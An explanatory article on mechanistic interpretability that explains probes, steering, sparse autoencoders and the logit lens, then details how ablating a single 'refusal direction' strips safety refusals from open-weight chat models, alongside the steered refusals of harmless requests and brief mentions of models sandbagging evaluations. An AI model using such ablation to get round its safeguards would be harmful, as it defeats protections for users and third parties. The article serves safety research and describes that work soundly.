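# Mechanistic interpretability for controlling refusals, detecting unsafe code and eliciting hidden knowledge in language models

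## How can a model's internal representations be read and changed?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks work by examining the computations inside them. Today they mainly study large language models, the text-predicting networks that chatbots and coding assistants run on. A language model computes millions of intermediate numbers for a passage of ordinary length, and anyone who has the model's parameters can record or overwrite those numbers while it runs. Researchers call methods that use this access white-box, and methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs black-box. In AI safety, researchers have used white-box methods to control when a model refuses a request, detect unsafe code, and recover information that a model represents internally but leaves out of its answers.

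Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his attempts to trace complete "circuits" inside neural networks. He started with networks that recognise images. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. They compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The transformers they studied had at most two layers and lacked one standard component, while GPT-3, which already existed, had 96 layers.

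Safety was part of the motive for mechanistic interpretability from the start. Elhage and colleagues noted that developers and users kept finding new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training had ended. A readable account of the computation might explain or anticipate such surprises. Another motive was distrust of behavioural tests, since a model may deliberately underperform in an evaluation or fit its answers to what the user believes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, modifying internal mechanisms and extracting latent knowledge among the field's goals. Detecting unsafe code is a case of monitoring, and controlling refusals is a case of modification. Eliciting hidden knowledge fits the third goal more loosely, because the review mostly discusses extracting knowledge for science, such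 as what a network that predicts protein structures could teach biologists. Safety researchers want similar techniques for models whose answers omit or contradict information in their activations.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model starts by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors run to hundreds of numbers in small models and to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of the current one, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that over a whole layer

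xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

where xₗ is the vector that enters layer l and Fₗ stands for everything the layer computes. The running total at each token is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the total by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A 20-token prompt in a 40-layer model therefore produces 800 residual-stream activations, each perhaps several thousand numbers long.

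Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a researcher who adds a vector to the stream partway through the model is changing it in the same way the layers do. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status and need not mean anything by themselves. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

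### Concepts as directions

If single coordinates do not carry meaning, directions might. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the distance an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

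where each d is the direction of a concept and each a is its strength. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the same idea as a plain sum of one vector per concept. To read off a concept, one projects the activation onto its direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) has a homely illustration: an input about the Matterhorn should produce an activation with large projections onto directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry".

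The idea predates current language models. Around 2013, researchers found that in vectors for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". Such arithmetic works less consistently than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

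Evidence from transformers is mixed in the same way. Experimenters have found linear directions for sentiment, latitude and political leaning, among much else, but they have also found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a spiral. So the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false for at least some models. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. How often a fact appears in the training data also seems to matter. In work that Lee and colleagues review, frequent pairings such as country and capital had a linear form, while rare ones such as company and chief executive did not.

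How accurately a linear classifier reads a model's internal representations can depend heavily on the concept it is trained to detect. Neel Nanda and colleagues looked for the state of the board inside a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers told white stones from black with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%. The model had a linear representation of the board that the colour labels had missed.

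Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. The choice of layer is a particular problem because the mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for six behaviours, including refusal, worked best at the fifteenth layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch, and in practice researchers try many layers and keep the one that works.

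### Finding a direction, reading it and changing it

The simplest way to find a direction needs two sets of texts that differ in the concept of interest. A researcher runs both through the model, averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts. With m₁ and m₀ for the two averages, the difference in means, scaled to length one, is

r = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

A linear probe reaches a similar end by training. It is a small classifier that takes an activation x and computes a score

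s = w·x + b

where w·x multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the score separates labelled examples as well as it can, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into a probability. The weight vector w is itself a direction. It need not coincide with the difference in means, because training also takes account of how the examples scatter around their averages. A common grade for a probe is AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.

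Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction during generation,

x′ = x + αr

with α setting the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and French texts average (3, 1) at some layer while English texts average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the unit direction is r = (1, 0). The second coordinate drops out because its average is the same for both languages. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites evidence that, in real models, a linear function of the activation gives the log-odds that the output language is French.

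A new text has the activation (2.5, 0.5). Its projection onto r is 2.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. The two averages project to 3 and 1, so a sensible threshold for the probe is halfway between them, at 2, which means w = (1, 0) and b = −2. The score is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the probe labels the text French, but the formula gives a probability of only about 0.62.

Steering with α = 2 produces (2.5, 0.5) + 2 × (1, 0) = (4.5, 0.5). Ablation produces (2.5, 0.5) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.5).

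The steered vector lies well past the French average of 3, in a region that ordinary French text may never reach, and later layers may respond to it in odd ways. The ablated vector has a first coordinate of 0, while English text averages 1, so ablation has produced an activation typical of neither language. A researcher who wanted an English-like activation would set the first coordinate to 1. Experiments with the "same" direction can disagree partly because researchers choose different strengths and methods of intervention.

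### Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

Differences in means and probes need a concept chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find concepts in the activations without such a list. They are motivated by what Elhage, Hume and colleagues named superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, yet they trained small networks that stored five features in two dimensions, provided that few features were active at once. Features whose directions aren't perpendicular interfere with one another. In the French example, suppose legal language has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding legal language at strength 2 to an English contract at (1, 1) gives (2.2, 2.6), which the French probe scores 0.2, wrongly flagging it as French. Ablating the French direction also unintentionally cuts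 the reading for legal language at strength 1 from 1 to 0.64.

Superposition would also explain why single neurons make such bad units of analysis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their SAE rewrites each activation in terms of a much longer list of features. An encoder computes the strength of each feature and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

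f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vectors d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary of feature directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

so that only a few features are active for any one token, with λ setting how hard the penalty bites. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a name. Once a feature has a name, its direction serves for reading, steering and ablation just as r does.

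Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Researchers later applied SAEs to larger models, but the reconstructions lost information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept a researcher needs. SAEs trained on general web text mostly had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did.

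The logit lens takes a different route and reads activations as words. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 by applying the model's final step too early:

logits = LayerNorm(x)·U

U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. The output ranks possible next tokens as if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these early guesses converge on the final answer over successive layers. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top guess was often just the input token, in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens first applies a learned correction to each layer's activation, Ax + b, trained to match the model's final output. It predicts that output much better than the uncorrected method. However, the correction can supply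 an answer before the model has finished computing it, which makes it harder to tell when and where the answer forms.

### What a probe, an intervention and a circuit can each establish

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses about causes, since a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output. Because activations have thousands of dimensions, a probe can also learn an incidental pattern in the dataset, such as text length or formatting, and then fail on other data. A difference between the data used to develop a method and the data it is later applied to is called distribution shift.

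An intervention gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether behaviour depends on the activation. If ablating a direction stops a behaviour, the behaviour needed something along that direction, at least on the inputs tested. If steering along the direction causes the behaviour, the direction is enough to trigger it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Activation patching is a finer tool that copies an activation from one run into another. For example, activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" can be inserted while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", the inserted activations carried information about the country. The test doesn't show which activations carry information the two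 prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Interventions can mislead. A large change to a model's activations can put it in states that never occur in normal use, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Ablating a component can also understate its role, because other components sometimes compensate when it is removed.

A circuit account aims to explain how the model computes a behaviour. Researchers pick a task, treat the model's components as nodes in a network, patch them to find which ones matter, and propose a function for each. Then they check whether that small subnetwork reproduces the full model's behaviour. This would be the most useful evidence for safety, since someone who knows the mechanism can predict the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, but it is also the hardest to get. Sharkey and colleagues report that circuits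 which match a model well on average can match it badly on individual inputs, and that researchers have tended to choose tasks for their simplicity.

Most safety applications rely on probes and interventions. Probes may be enough for a monitor. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a detector that cannot distinguish a model recognising deception from a model producing it will still catch the deception, though it will also raise false alarms. Work on refusal also has evidence from interventions, since researchers have changed whether models refuse by editing a direction. Researchers mostly lack an explanation of how the weights produce these directions, so they have to test a probe or steering vector on each new model or kind of input to learn whether it still works.

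## How was the refusal direction found, and what does it control?

Developers make a chat model in two broad stages. Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts the next token and does not refuse anything by default. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Refusals are convenient to study because they tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so the first word of an answer often shows whether the model will refuse. The work that led to the refusal direction started as a search for a circuit.

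### Six attention heads in Llama-2

Arditi and Obeso (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, studied Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. They used the template "Tell me how to make a …" to write 16 harmful instructions, with objects such as a gun or a virus, and 16 harmless ones, with objects such as a pie or a teddy bear. Only the object varied, so the surrounding words could not explain a difference in the activations. They measured refusal as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure" at the start of the answer, and this score separated the two sets cleanly.

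Arditi and Obeso then ran the model on harmless requests and patched in activations from harmful ones. As expected, this worked at the object's own token in an early layer, which amounts to swapping "pie" for "bomb", and at the last token in a late layer, which replaces the output directly. It also worked in layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the formatting after the request, a token with no obvious connection to harm. When they replaced the activation there at layer 9, the model's answer was still about pie, but it declined to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". They took this as a sign that the model represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful.

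Most of the signal at the bracket came from attention in layers 5 to 10. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, and six heads passed the researchers' threshold. Patching only those six had a partial effect. The model offered to help with the pie but warned against recipes involving drugs or underage labour. When the researchers doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused. In preliminary tests with other prompt formats, the same four heads appeared every time.

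The six heads could cause a refusal, but the model could still refuse without them. Arditi and Obeso told a reader who asked about this that they had tried replacing the heads' outputs on a harmful request with those from a harmless request, and had also tried ablating the heads. The model still refused strongly both times, which suggested that other components could trigger refusal too.

The refusal direction was a by-product of the experiment on the six heads. For each head, Arditi and Obeso computed the difference in means between its outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. The six vectors were similar, so they averaged them into one "refusal direction". Adding it to the residual stream made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting it suppressed refusal, which silencing the heads had failed to do, probably because other components also write along this direction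 and subtracting it affects their output too. At this stage the evidence was a handful of completions from one model.

### From a circuit to a single feature

Arditi and Obeso continued the project with a larger team and at first kept looking for a circuit. They write in an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that the standard methods gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight into refusal. They suggest in a footnote that there may be no distinct refusal circuit to find, because models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to change a model's weights only slightly and to adjust existing machinery instead of building new circuits.

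The team therefore shifted from identifying the components that produce refusals to studying what those components jointly represent. They hypothesized a bottleneck in which many kinds of harmful requests activate the same intermediate feature, and the model refuses once that feature is present. If so, inserting the feature should make a model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

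Earlier work supported the first prediction. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues had added a "harmfulness" direction to the model Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The second prediction was much less certain. Nina Panickssery and colleagues had steered refusal in multiple-choice answers, but the same vector did not work on open-ended ones.

### The experiment on 13 models

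Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested both predictions on 13 chat models with public weights. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

To find a direction, the researchers sampled 128 harmful instructions from three public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so the contrast is looser than the one with pies and bombs. The researchers used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose among candidate directions, and ran the final tests on prompts they had not used in either step.

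They also had to decide where to read the activations. A chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches these tokens, and because they are the same for every prompt, any difference in their activations must come from the text before them. The researchers computed a difference in means at each of these tokens in every layer, which yields 160 candidate directions for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens.

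To compare candidates quickly, the researchers estimated refusal from the probability that an answer would begin with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" in "I cannot". Adding a candidate had to induce refusals of harmless prompts, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on those prompts nearly unchanged. The researchers excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent the word "I" rather than a more abstract concept. They chose the remaining candidate whose ablation most reduced refusals of harmful prompts.

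In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last token of the template. The layer varied far more. It was about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B and more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B, so knowing a good layer in one model is little help in finding one in another.

The researchers checked whether each final answer contained any of a dozen refusal phrases, and they used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model, to classify it as safe or unsafe. Either check alone can be misleading. One altered model, when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, answered that the Earth is round without using a refusal phrase. Another wrote that it could not help, then supplied the harmful content.

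In the first causal test, the researchers added the direction at the layer it came from while the models responded to 100 harmless Alpaca requests. Models that normally answered such requests now refused them. Gemma 7B refused to describe the health benefits of yoga, which it said "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and called a request for a list of verbs illegal and unethical.

This effect varied widely between models. With the direction added, the average log-odds of a refusal on the harmless validation prompts was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, or odds of more than 2,000 to 1. In Llama-3 70B it was 0.13, slightly above even odds. The selection procedure may be partly responsible, since it ranked candidate directions by the effect of ablating them and required only a minimum effect from adding them.

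The second test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories including fraud, malware and privacy. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction throughout the model sharply reduced refusals across the families. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. About one answer in seven had no refusal phrase but was still harmless, like the one about the flat Earth. The result also showed that refusal training is fragile in models with public weights.

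An intervention that damaged a model's general abilities could also stop it from refusing, so Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on every model with and without the direction. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table gives scores for five of the models before and after ablation.

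| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, the average loss was below 1%, and most individual changes were indistinguishable from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which dropped more than six points in mathematics.

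Ablating the direction lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics on which safety training might well change a model's answers. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the ordinary Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. With the direction ablated, it suggested reasons for government secrecy. So the direction seems to influence how readily a model contradicts a user, as well as whether it refuses outright.

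### What the two tests establish

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and the evidence is good for the 13 models and the requests they tested. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it removed most refusals of harmful ones. The six heads in Llama-2 had passed only the first of these tests. The altered Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the ablation had not merely blocked the usual words.

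What the direction represents is less certain. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in content, and the models also responded to them differently, so the difference in means could reflect either. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what the direction does, and acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple description.

Their own data give some support to the view that the direction represents harm. They took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. Activations in the base models aligned with it on harmful prompts and much less on harmless ones, as in the chat models. Since base models don't refuse harmful requests, the direction seems unlikely to represent a decision to refuse in them. They suggest that the representation exists before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning connects it to refusal.

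Later researchers have tried to separate harm from refusal by changing which prompts they compare. *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Subtracting the averages then cancels much of what harmful prompts have in common. Some difference in harmfulness may remain, since the refused prompts could also be the more blatantly harmful ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

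Neither causal test shows how a model judges that a request is harmful, because both intervene on the direction itself. The April 2024 post acknowledges an incomplete understanding of how the model computes the direction from a request and how it turns the direction into the text of a refusal. A developer who can control refusals this way therefore still cannot predict which harmless requests the model will mistake for harmful ones.

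The tests don't rule out other mechanisms of refusal, and one experiment in the same paper suggests that another exists. Arditi and colleagues gave models without the refusal direction 159 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench. With no system prompt (a set of instructions that precedes the conversation), Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of them. With Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe and avoid harmful content, the figure fell to 23%. In Llama-2 70B, the same prompt reduced it from 63% to 4%.

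Written instructions in the system prompt thus still prevented most harmful answers in Llama-2 after the direction was removed, but not in Qwen. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests with its own minimal system prompt and to 76% with Llama-2's. The researchers suspect that the Llama-2 models respond more strongly to system prompts in general, but they did not establish why.

The ablation test also used only harmful requests, but models decline other requests because they lack an ability or necessary information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that different categories of refusal have different directions.

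### Newer models

Arditi and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for untested models, especially larger, proprietary or future ones. Researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment on newer models, with mixed results.

The clearest success is in *Genesis Steering*, where Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2024, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which share a base model but were fine-tuned differently. For each of seven safety datasets, they computed a vector as the difference in means between 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers. They added the vector on harmless prompts and subtracted it on harmful ones, at a range of strengths, and counted how many prompts switched from answer to refusal or the reverse. Averaged over the two directions of change, the best vector switched 99% of prompts in Tülu-3-8B and 96% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the worst switched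 73% and 67%.

Refusal in both models therefore responds strongly to a single direction, but the effect depends heavily on the choice of examples. The measure is also generous, because a prompt counted as switched if any tested strength produced a coherent response of the desired kind, even if no single strength worked for every prompt. Bodin and colleagues subtracted the vector, whereas Arditi and colleagues had ablated it, so the results from Bodin and colleagues are more direct evidence that the vector can control refusal than that refusal depends on it.

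There is less evidence for models released in 2025. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, and from Llama-3.1-8B. It uses both addition and ablation as sanity checks, then measures how closely the activations for different questions align with the direction. These activations are taken at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B, the same positions that Arditi and colleagues selected for the earlier Qwen models and for Llama-3. This suggests the method is still useful in practice, though a sanity check is weaker evidence than a full replication.

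GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, is a clear counterexample. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction whose ablation removed refusal in this model on a held-out set of requests from varied categories, and concludes that no such direction is a bottleneck for refusal there. The paper also found that refusal in OLMo-3, another 2025 model, is spread over the contributions of many attention heads. GPT-OSS-20B differs from the 13 original models in several ways, such as writing a chain of thought before it answers, and the failed ablation does not show which difference is responsible.

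Training on more varied refusals is one possible cause. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that when refusals in the training data begin in varied ways, refusal can occupy more dimensions of activation space and depend less on any one of them. If so, the single direction found in 2024 was partly a result of developers training their models on uniform refusals, and it could weaken or disappear as training methods change. None of these replications includes a model released in 2026, and only developers, or outsiders they give access to, can run the test on proprietary models.

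## Is refusal one mechanism or several?

Arditi and colleagues tested only refusals of harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests that are too vague, that require knowledge they lack, or that a text program can't carry out. If a single mechanism produces all these refusals, a developer who adjusts it for one kind will change the others too. If there are several, an intervention aimed at safety could leave some refusals unchanged.

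### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 groups of prompts that lead models to decline. Six groups concern safety, content policy or professional advice, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two ask for abilities the model lacks or treat it as a person with a body, and two contain questions too incomplete or indeterminate to answer. The last group is harmless requests that sound dangerous, which models tend to refuse by mistake. In three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers computed a difference in means for each group, using 32 of its prompts and 32 that the model should answer.

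They compared the directions by cosine similarity. For two directions of length one, this is the dot product r₁·r₂, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety groups were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

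The researchers then steered with each direction on 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unaltered model refused exactly half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Steering with any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Overall accuracy stayed near 50%, so steering made the model refuse more without making it better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

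Some of this uniformity comes from the design, because the researchers looked for steering strengths that made the models refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts. The direction from incomplete questions was also an exception, since it raised refusals only to 65–70% in Llama 3 8B and had almost no effect in Qwen 7B. But correct and mistaken refusals also rose together at weaker strengths, whichever direction the researchers used.

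The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction for human traits made the model stress that it was not human. The one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and several safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Ablation separated the groups more clearly. When the researchers removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the four groups about missing abilities or information. The size of the drop is uncertain, because on a pooled set of refused prompts from all the groups, ablating a direction derived from one of the main safety datasets changed only 2 to 14% of the refusals, depending on the model. Either way, many refusals depend on something other than the safety direction.

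### Why different directions can have the same effect

The paper's explanation relies on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each group, the researchers found the SAE features that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones, at the token just before the response. They then rebuilt each group's direction from its own refusal features, and the rebuilt directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. A small core of features recurred across groups, including ones for harmful requests and prohibited content. A larger number appeared in only one or a few groups, such as features tied to legal disclaimers or to curt replies like "I don't understand". A language model labelled the features, and its labels are not wholly reliable, since some core features looked like "harm" in one dataset and "missing capability" in another.

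A simplified calculation shows how a common core could make distinct directions act as one control. Suppose that two refusal directions are equal mixtures of a common component c and a component of their own:

r₁ = 0.71c + 0.71p₁

r₂ = 0.71c + 0.71p₂

where c, p₁ and p₂ are perpendicular and have length one. The cosine similarity of r₁ and r₂ is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, which is in the middle of the range in Gemma. Adding either direction at strength 10 moves the activation 7.1 units along c. If later layers produce a refusal whenever c passes some threshold, both directions will trigger it, and p₁ and p₂ will affect only the wording.

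Ablation does not have this symmetry, because removing r₁ from an activation that consists of r₂ leaves half of the original amount of c. If half is enough to pass the threshold, the model still refuses. This would explain the refusals that remained when the researchers removed the safety direction.

The calculation does not work for the almost perpendicular pairs, since they have hardly any component in common. Their similar effects must arise in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) points out that perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because a layer can read one and write the other. Suppose an activation is (2, 0) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 2). If a researcher ablates the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the layer adds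 nothing, so the second coordinate stays at 0 too.

A low cosine similarity between two refusal directions shows only that they differ at one layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected, including in later layers. They found several refusal directions that meet this standard, which is better evidence of separate mechanisms than low cosine similarity.

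The same researchers found that refusal directions come in whole families. They started from a random direction and used gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to adjust it until it controlled refusals with little effect on other answers. They then extended the search to a set of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … and required every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … with each λ ≥ 0

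to control refusals too. Such a set is a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Negative weights are excluded because they would push against refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

A difference in means is thus one workable direction among infinitely many, and it isn't the one with the fewest side effects. Ablating it in Gemma 2 9B lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. Part of the effect on truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues observed probably came from content that the averages captured besides refusal.

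A cone could still reflect a single mechanism, since later layers might process all of its directions in the same way, and controlling refusals may take only one of them. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it, with further directions adding little. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and one was enough for safety refusals. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions with comparable control, which fits the finding of cones.

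### Refusals without a safety reason

The outcome was different when Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Ablating those directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. Ablating the directions for safety refusals also had little effect.

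This comparison is somewhat uneven. Wang and colleagues extracted the safety directions from requests alone, but the general ones from requests followed by complete answers, reading the activation at the last token. A direction found there may reflect that the text already contains a refusal and have little to do with the decision to refuse. An explicit instruction also remains available to the model throughout its answer. In Llama-2, a written safety instruction had likewise prevented most harmful answers after researchers ablated the refusal direction.

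Refusals that stem from ignorance have more in common with safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using prompts matched in topic and form. For example, "How can I find the phone number for …?" can be about a nonexistent person, whose number the model cannot know, or a real person whose number is private. For each pair, they wrote two similar questions that the model should answer. They kept 213 sets of four questions on which all six of their models behaved as intended. Three were ordinary chat models, and the other three were versions of them further trained in both kinds of refusal.

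The two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them. This is not separate evidence that the directions overlap, because the projection can be calculated from the cosine similarity. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71.

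The probes transferred better in one direction than the other. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their matched controls was 80 to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction contains more of what the two kinds of refusal share. Alternatively, the ignorance probe, which was about 95% accurate on its own task, may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, and this would not help it detect private or dangerous requests.

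The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The two directions are most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the layers. The component specific to ignorance stays near zero until the last layers. When they applied the logit lens there in one of the tuned models, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from "legal" and "privacy".

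The order of events is less certain than this account suggests. The last layers prepare the next word, so the late split may be where the model chooses its wording. The gap between the two probes was already present in early layers, which implies that the two kinds of refusal differ in some other way from early on. Steering gave the account some causal support, since adding either direction usually made the model refuse more questions it should answer. The increase was large in the tuned Llama model and small in the tuned Gemma model.

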